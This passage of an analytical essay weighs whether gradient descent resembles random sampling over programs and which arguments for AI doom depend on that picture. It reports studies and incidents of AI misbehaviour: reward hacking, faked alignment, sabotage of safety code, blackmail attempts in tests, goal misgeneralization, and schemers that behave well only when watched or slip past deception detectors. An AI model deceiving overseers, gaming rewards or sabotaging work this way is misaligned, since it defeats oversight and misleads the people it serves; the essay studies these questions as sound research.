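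Furman also cites an experiment in which the same type of network generalized well from real labels and memorized random ones. The network's size can't explain the difference, because it was the same in both cases. He suggests that a short program could produce the real labels but not the random ones, so a learner that prefers short programs would generalize only from the real ones. This explanation fits the evidence, but so does a preference for simple functions, whatever program computes them.

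Furman's essay says that gradient descent is "nothing like enumerative search over discrete programs". It might still reach similar results to a method like Levin's through a very different process, but Furman regards this as a hypothesis and accepts that clean examples of learned algorithms are rare and might be exceptions.

He answers the objection that most networks look like a mess by comparing them to the chip in an old games console. The chip certainly runs programs, but neuroscientists who studied it one transistor at a time would learn little about the games. This is a fair reason not to give up too early. But if a mess never counts against the hypothesis, we can learn whether it is true of most networks only by finding algorithms in them.

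A more basic problem is that nobody has defined the space of programs that training supposedly searches. If we gradually change a network's weights from a setting that runs one program to a setting that runs another, its behaviour also changes gradually, and there is no obvious point at which the first program becomes the second. Furman says that making his hypothesis precise would require a geometric notion of program space that doesn't exist yet.

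He thinks the answer may involve changes to the weights that have no effect on what the network computes. For example, if a unit never activates, a large network behaves like a smaller one, so a program's effective size can vary even though the number of weights is fixed. Weight settings like this take up more room in parameter space, so a random draw would favour them. Gradients also vanish in directions that change nothing, so SGD could be slow to leave these settings.

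One reader objected that a network with its weights filled in is already a program, and that all networks of the same design have the same length. The reader thought Furman must mean simple functions. Furman replied that there is an "effective program" between the weights and the function, and that training depends on it, since two networks can compute the same function but have different gradients. He is right about the gradients, which is why the selection claim needed a qualification at the start. But it will be hard to test whether training prefers short effective programs until someone can measure them.

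### Where gradient descent goes its own way

A reader asked Furman whether the probability of a function might simply be the chance that random weights compute it, given that those weights fit the data. Furman thought there was a good chance that this was "like 80% of the story", but he gave two kinds of task as evidence that it can't be the full explanation.

Learning a pseudorandom function is one task where SGD doesn't behave like a draw from a space of programs. Such a function is a short formula whose outputs look random to anyone who doesn't know the key. A large enough network can contain the formula and the key, so a learner that could consider every setting of the weights would find them from fairly few examples. SGD can't do this in any reasonable time, because if it could, it would break the cryptography that relies on such functions.

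The other is parity, where the network must determine whether the number of 1s among certain inputs is odd. If k of the n inputs matter, learning the task by gradient descent takes computation on the order of n^k. With 30 inputs, that is 27,000 when three of them matter and about 590 trillion when ten do. Both rules are easy to describe, so program length explains little of the difference. The difference arises because no single input gives any information about the answer, which leaves gradient descent with very little signal to follow.

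The order of learning can then make a large difference. Another of Furman's readers recalled an experiment on combining the answers to k simple image problems in this way. Networks trained only on the final answer stopped learning at about k = 4, while networks given help on the individual problems could learn tasks up to about k = 20. According to Furman, theoretical work on such tasks shows that what SGD learns early can affect what it learns later, which doesn't happen for an ideal Bayesian learner. The starting point can matter too, as it did for the single unit in the eight-row example.

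The experiment that Belrose and Pope cited found badly generalizing networks close to the ones SGD normally reaches, so distance can't be the reason SGD avoids them. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) describes an older possible explanation, that good solutions lie in flat valleys and bad ones in sharp ravines, which can be very close but too narrow to hit often. The poisoned network's smaller volume fits this idea. But a random draw and a method that moves in steps could both easily miss a narrow ravine, so the experiment doesn't show which of them training resembles.

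### From small networks to frontier models

| Evidence | Number of weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | About 227,000 | About 3,830 sums |
| Pakman and colleagues | 75,958 to 151,862, each −1 or 1 | 30 to 600 pictures |
| Scherlis and Belrose, image classifier | 3.4 million | A standard set of small photographs |
| Scherlis and Belrose, language model | 31 million | A large collection of text |

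The expressiveness claim is fairly safe to extend to frontier models, which have many billions of weights, because a larger network can usually encode whatever a smaller one of the same kind can. The sampling claim is harder to extend. More data seems to make the results of SGD more like random draws, but greater width can make them less alike, and frontier models have far more data and width than smaller networks.

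It is also unclear how to define the random draw for a language model. In most of the small experiments, researchers draw from networks that get every training example right. No model can predict every next word in a large collection of text, so there are no such networks to draw from. Researchers can instead give each setting of the weights a probability that falls as its loss rises, but the result then depends on how steeply the probability falls.

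Developers also train frontier models in stages. They usually train a model to predict text, then train the same weights further with examples of good answers and with rewards. A random draw from all the networks that do well in the last stage would lose everything the model had learned earlier, including most of what makes it useful. A realistic version of the sampling claim therefore has to include the earlier stages, and perhaps their order.

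These experiments also measure accuracy or changes in output on ordinary data, not goals. A network that behaved differently on one input in a million could have almost the same test accuracy as one that never did. Scherlis and Belrose hope that measuring volumes will eventually help detect scheming, but they haven't tried it on a model that schemes. They also propose a more direct test of the volume hypothesis: estimating the share of possible starting points that lead to a particular behaviour after training. That share is almost exactly the probability that SGD will produce the behaviour, so the test doesn't rely on assuming that training works like a random draw.

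## Which pessimistic conclusions about learned goals depend on this picture?

Writers who fear advanced AI usually argue for some conclusion about a trained AI's goals as a step between the size of program space and disaster. Five such conclusions come up repeatedly: training will produce internal optimizers; their goals will differ from the objective that training scored; schemers are the default; nobody can tell an AI's goals from its behaviour in training; and those goals will be alien, as if someone had picked them at random from all possible minds. Not all of these conclusions depend on the sampling claim, that training is like a random draw from a weighted space of programs.

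Most of the five appear in the work of Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Rob Bensinger gave a shorter case in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. *IABIED Book Review* quotes its thesis that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

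### Will training produce internal optimizers?

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky describes a "relatively simple core structure that explains why complicated cognitive machines work". He thinks this structure is why general intelligence exists, instead of a separate trick for every problem, and why humans could reach the Moon. He expects enough training to build the same structure into an AI, which would make it "a powerful inner optimizer".

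The argument assumes that a network can encode a planner, that a planner does better than a bundle of habits on hard and varied tasks, and that training finds whatever does better. The first premise is the expressiveness claim. The second depends on the tasks, and the 2019 paper's toy model gives a reason to think it will often hold. The third could fail even if a planner would score well, because gradient descent has to reach it through small improvements.

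Someone who accepts the sampling claim can skip that problem. If the shortest program for a hard task is a planner, a random draw that gives shorter programs more weight will probably return a planner. Yudkowsky's word "simple" suggests this argument, but he doesn't say how he measures simplicity or show that gradient descent favours it.

Even without the sampling claim, it is reasonable to expect AI systems to plan more as developers reward them for finishing longer and more varied tasks, because the developers are then deliberately training for planning. This conclusion is weaker than "training will produce an internal optimizer", and it leaves open whether a system that plans would have a single fixed objective.

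Bensinger tries to argue without this conclusion. He calls it a misconception that the danger comes from something murky about agents, and writes that the danger "is in the cognitive work" needed for very hard tasks. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected strongly in a reply in the comments on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. Ngo is worried precisely about agents that try to achieve goals. Bensinger's alternative relies on a random draw much more heavily than the argument it replaces.

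### Will their goals differ from what training scored?

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky claims that training an AI hard on an exact loss function doesn't give it an internal copy of that function that it would keep pursuing in new circumstances. On their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say an AI might pursue something different from what its developers trained it to pursue because "there are many ways to perform well in training."

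The example there is an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might come to prefer smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, and would most likely have a mixture of many such preferences. All of them would lead it to paint the barn.

This follows from the expressiveness and selection claims if it means only that the AI *could* have any of these preferences, because a network can encode any of them and they all get the same score. The step to "most likely" needs a further premise, such as a weighting under which mixtures of odd preferences are common, which is a sampling claim, or an account of how preferences form during training.

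Yudkowsky gives the beginnings of such an account. He writes that "the first semi-outer-aligned solutions found" by a realistic search will not have adopted the training objective. This claim is about the order in which a search finds solutions, much like the 2019 paper's argument that proxies should develop first, and it doesn't require a random draw. But he supports it mainly with the example of human evolution and a mention of "deep theoretical reasons", so its strength depends on how much we can learn about gradient descent from evolution.

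He also argues that training corrects beliefs better than goals. If an AI has a wrong belief, its predictions fail and the next update corrects it. But reality "doesn't 'hit back'" against a goal that fits the training cases but goes wrong elsewhere.

Training also doesn't correct beliefs that are wrong only outside the training data, so the contrast between beliefs and goals is weaker than it looks. In the eight-row example, no score on the six training rows shows whether the other two are right. Networks still get many new cases right, so something besides the score must be helping them, and it might help with goals too. Yudkowsky's point is stronger when applied to what happens after training. A capable AI can keep testing its beliefs against the world, but no such test will show that it has the wrong goal.

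*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) provides direct evidence from CoinRun, a simple video game. The researchers rewarded an agent in training for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it had learned to go right, so it ran to the right-hand end and often ignored the coin.

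The researchers then found that placing the coin at random in only about 2% of the training levels was enough to correct most of the problem.

The first result shows that an agent can stay competent while it pursues something its developers didn't intend. The second is hard to reconcile with the idea that training fails *because* there are many ways to perform well. Moving a few coins still left astronomically many policies that fit all the training levels and did something useless in every other level. If every policy that fit the training levels had been equally likely, the change would have made almost no difference.

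The researchers knew which coincidence to remove from CoinRun, a small game, but developers of a more general system may not know what else always goes along with the thing they reward. It's also unclear whether the agent had the kind of goal that worries Yudkowsky, since it could have run to the right without comparing plans. So the experiment supports both the worry that learned goals can be wrong and the hope that better data can fix them, but we can't use it to estimate how often either will happen in a much more capable AI.

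### Are schemers the default?

Hubinger gave two arguments for this conclusion. One counts models and depends on the sampling claim and a weighting that nobody has worked out. The other compares the changes that gradient descent would have to make, so it depends on a correct account of those changes instead.

Yudkowsky relies on neither in *AGI Ruin*. He expects an AI to start deceiving its developers once it is intelligent enough to see that looking aligned is useful. Under the 2019 paper's three conditions for deceptive alignment, scheming is a sensible plan, so we don't need a draw from program space to explain it. But the argument doesn't show how likely those conditions are.

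It also predicts that schemers would be absent from weaker systems. Yudkowsky guesses that if deception is about average among alignment problems in how early it appears, around half of the problems will first appear after it does. He says this is how one might guess "being otherwise ignorant", so the guess again relies on the principle of indifference, applied to dates instead of goals.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, three founders of the AI company Mechanize, argue against this kind of reasoning in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They imagine a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Nobody would conclude that the cookies are probably poisoned, even though many goals could explain the gesture, including a plot to poison everyone, and one could even say that most possible goals related to sharing cookies are not generous.

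The coworker example is a good reply to anyone who moves from "many possible goals" to "probably a bad one", because it shows that the probability has to come from evidence. It works less well as reassurance about AI. We trust the coworker because we have long experience of people who bring cookies, and because humans resemble each other. We have less experience with a new kind of AI, and none of it involves systems that could get away with the plot.

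### Can behaviour in training reveal a goal?

The pessimists' case is strongest here. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that an AI which understands its situation can choose its outputs to deceive people, so they can't rely on its behaviour to settle questions it might deceive them about. He also says there is no general method for giving a system a particular inner property, as opposed to an outward behaviour that a loss function can score.

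If a network could contain either of two goals, and both would lead to the same outputs in training, we can't tell from its training scores which one it has. This conclusion depends only on the claims about expressiveness and selection.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the point to chatbots in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, another page on their website. They call language models "noisy sources of evidence", because developers trained them repeatedly until they said friendly things. A model that plays a grizzled sea captain doesn't become one, and they think the same may be true of a model that plays a friendly assistant.

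But behaviour outside training can still be evidence. Suppose an AI that really wants to help would behave well in 99% of unusual situations, while one with strange drives that usually lead to helpfulness would do so in 90%. Each bad case multiplies the odds in favour of strange drives by 10, and each good case multiplies the odds in favour of real helpfulness by 1.1, so about 24 good cases cancel one bad one.

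In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith makes the same complaint without the numbers. He thinks people who worry about alignment often count a chatbot's strange outbursts as a sign that alignment is hard, but don't count the rarity of such outbursts as a sign that it is easy. In the example above, that would mean multiplying by 10 and never by 1.1.

The calculation doesn't work for a schemer that can tell when people are testing it. Such a schemer would behave well in every test, so good results would not distinguish it from an AI that wants to help. Researchers would have to look inside the network or find situations in which the schemer doesn't know that anyone is watching.

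If a detector recognized deceptive thoughts inside the network, developers could also add its output to the loss, and the selection claim would no longer be strictly true. Yudkowsky anticipates this in *AGI Ruin*, arguing that training against a detector partly favours better thoughts and partly favours bad thoughts that the detector misses. The selection claim then applies to the detector, because training selects for whatever makes it report no problem. Developers can avoid this by using the detector only to check the finished model.

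### Bensinger's random plan

The conclusion that an AI's goals will be alien depends most on the sampling claim. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that AI is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". On the book's website, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* predicts that AI will steer toward something that seems "pointless and alien" to us.

Bensinger comes closest to describing a random draw. He asks the reader to imagine picking a plan at random from all the plans one could write down, weighted by length, knowing only that it would achieve some superhumanly hard goal, such as inventing a fast computer emulation of a human brain. He argues that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone, because hard goals require powerful abilities and nearly any plan works better if it also gathers resources and removes threats. Humans can be threats, and their bodies are made of useful resources.

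He then argues that current machine learning is heading towards systems that are more like such a random plan than like anything a civilization of human geniuses would come up with, at least in the respects he cares about. He adds in a footnote: "Obviously, neither is a particularly good approximation for ML systems." He explains that we feel safe with real-life plans because they are weak or because humans made them, and that AI plans will have neither protection.

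The draw resembles Solomonoff's prior, except that it picks plans rather than programs. One commenter on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* doubted that lethal plans would dominate even this draw. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that instructions for seizing resources add 30 bits to a plan, which divides its weight by about a billion. Raising the plan's chance of success from 1% to 100% would make up only a factor of 100.

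Lethal plans might instead dominate because the shortest plan that works could be "build an AI that wants this and let it work out the rest", which needs no separate instructions about resources. But then the danger comes from an agent with a goal, and Bensinger had hoped to make the argument without relying on one.

Quintin Pope objected to the comparison with machine learning, writing that SGD does nothing like "randomly sample from the set of all low loss NN parameter configurations". A defender answered that it does sample from that set, but "with a different bias/prior". Pope replied that one can describe any training process this way, whatever it favours, so the description alone can't support a frightening conclusion. Anyone arguing for doom has to say which configurations training favours and how that differs from human learning.

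Pope is right about this, and the defender more or less accepted it in his next message. He suggested that Bensinger instead say that human plans come from a distribution shaped by human biology and culture, and that large neural networks lack those influences. This argument is better because it gives a cause. It can also be tested against evidence, since today's networks learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

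### Are the failures alien or human?

Barnett and colleagues centred their criticism on that evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares had listed cases of bad behaviour that they thought fit a theory of "alien drives". An early version of Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail and wrote self-spreading malware in tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tasks, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues replied that these behaviours are "distinctly human, not alien", because Hitler was a real person and humans also cheat and blackmail.

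Barnett and colleagues argue that "you do get what you train for." Like earlier critics of the evolution analogy, they prefer to compare training with upbringing. In their example, someone who grows up in a culture that universally condemns lending at interest will reliably come to condemn it too.

In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. replies almost line by line. S.K. points to stranger cases, such as the fascination with spirals that GPT-4o developed in some conversations, which nobody has explained well, and notes that Grok's outburst followed an employee's ordinary instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, rather than an attempt to break the model. S.K. also doubts the lending example, because many people raised to condemn sex outside marriage have it anyway.

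S.K.'s best point is that AIs with the motives of ordinary people would not be safe either, and that aligning them might be as hard as stopping the Germans from supporting the Nazis. A reader of the Mechanize essay on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly called alien preferences a red herring, since a single selfish superintelligent human would be dangerous too.

Carlsmith takes a position between the two sides. He notes that a language model learns human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early, before developers start to shape its behaviour. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't make them care about it. A model that knows a concept is more likely to care about it, though it may not. When current models seek power or deceive people, he finds that they mostly do so for reasons a human can understand, such as finishing a task, playing a character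 or trying to be harmless.

He still thinks it plausible that current models' motives would seem strange to us if we really understood them. He worries about this less than Yudkowsky and Soares do because he wants AI systems to refuse dangerous actions, rather than to have long-term goals that are safe for a superintelligence to pursue without limit. An AI with odd motives could still reliably turn down chances to seize power, just as an image classifier can be useful despite making mistakes no human would.

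On the website, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the point about human data in *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?* They agree that the data make human concepts more salient to AI, but they don't expect an AI to steer toward "love" or "kindness" exactly as people mean those words. They may well be right. This supports the conclusion that an AI's goals will not be exactly ours, which is much weaker than the claim that those goals will resemble a random pick from all possible minds.

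### What bad training data spreads to

Some recent experiments on how a flaw in training spreads bear on this dispute. In the best-known, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. For instance, it praised Nazis or said that AI should enslave humans. When the users in the examples instead asked for insecure code to use in a security class, the harmful answers largely disappeared, even though the code was just as insecure.

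Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar with reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), they gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tests, then rewarded it on real coding tasks where the cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began pretending to be aligned, and in one test it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research 12% of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other bad behaviour went away.

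Reward hacking differs from the failure in CoinRun, where the agent learned something other than what training scored. When a model learns to cheat on tests, the developers have scored the wrong thing and the model has learned exactly that. The spread from cheating to sabotage is more worrying, because nobody rewarded sabotage.

These results support worry about learned goals, because they show that a narrow flaw in training can make a model behave harmfully on subjects the training never touched. But the models moved consistently towards a kind of villain familiar from human writing, whereas a random draw from the functions that fit the new data would almost always give unrelated or meaningless answers to questions about history or politics. The direction also depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's character, since a sentence about a security class was enough to change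 it.

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues investigated why models they trained on bad medical advice became harmful in general. To get a model that was bad only at medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing its other answers. The generally harmful models fit the training data with smaller changes to the weights than the narrow ones did, and they held up better under random disturbances.

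This is a measured inductive bias, and it favours the worse outcome. It also fits the volume hypothesis fairly well, because a solution that survives random disturbances occupies a larger region of parameter space. So these experiments don't rule out every claim that training resembles random sampling. Sampling by volume from the parameter settings near an already trained language model might produce the same results. But the experiments are evidence against the claim that training resembles a draw from all possible minds, in which human writing would have no special place.

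### The five conclusions compared

| Conclusion | What it needs | What remains without the sampling claim |
|---|---|---|
| Training will produce internal optimizers | The expressiveness claim, plus either sampling by program length or a path that training can follow to a planner | Planning becomes more likely as tasks get longer and more varied |
| Their goals will differ from what training scored | Expressiveness and selection for "could"; sampling or an account of the path for "will" | Goals can differ, as in CoinRun, and better data can sometimes correct them |
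| Schemers are the default | Sampling with a stated weighting, or an account of how goals change in training | An AI with a long-term goal that developers would remove has a reason to scheme |
| Nobody can tell goals from behaviour in training | Expressiveness and selection | Nearly all of it, though behaviour in new situations is some evidence unless the AI is hiding its goals |
| The goals will be alien | Sampling, with a weighting that gives human-like goals a tiny share | Goals may be strange in places and will probably not match ours exactly |

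### Can uncertainty make disaster more likely?

The book's thesis is that everyone will almost certainly die, which is stronger than any of the surviving conclusions in the table. Carlsmith reconstructs an argument for this thesis that doesn't require alien goals. It concludes that we lose everything if an AI's goals aren't exactly right, the world it most wants is therefore worthless to us, and it is powerful enough to get that world. He accepts much of this for an AI that pursues long-term goals as hard as it can, but objects that developers can aim for a different kind of AI.

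Yudkowsky has another argument for high confidence, which Bensinger quotes from a conversation with Aryeh Englander. Englander asked how anyone could be so sure when other informed people disagree. Yudkowsky answered that the less we trust any argument about the future, the more we should expect the solar system to end up in a random one of its possible arrangements, and "Almost zero of those have humans in them." So in his view, doubt doesn't move the odds towards 50-50.

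This is a counting argument about arrangements of matter, and it has the usual weakness. Almost no arrangements of matter contain a working bridge, but being unsure about an engineer's methods doesn't make it nearly certain that no bridge will appear, because the engineer is trying to build one. AI developers are also trying to get a particular result. Yudkowsky presents the argument as an aid to intuition and says it isn't fully valid. Englander's point was that some rival views would make disaster much less likely if they were true, so giving them any weight has to lower the estimate. The quoted exchange doesn't really answer him.

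Barnett and colleagues think the deeper problem is that the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable", because it makes no testable predictions about current systems. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, which assesses their essay, agrees on this point. However well current models behave, a pessimist can answer that future models will be different or that current ones are hiding something.

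The charge fits some of the five conclusions better than others. Researchers can test whether learned goals differ from what training rewarded, and in CoinRun they did. They can also look for planning inside networks. If learned goals were like those of minds picked at random from all possible minds, the failures of trained models should mostly make no sense to us, but so far most of them do. The prediction that schemers will appear only in systems capable of taking over is much harder to test safely. It implies good behaviour until then, but seeing that behaviour is not evidence for it.
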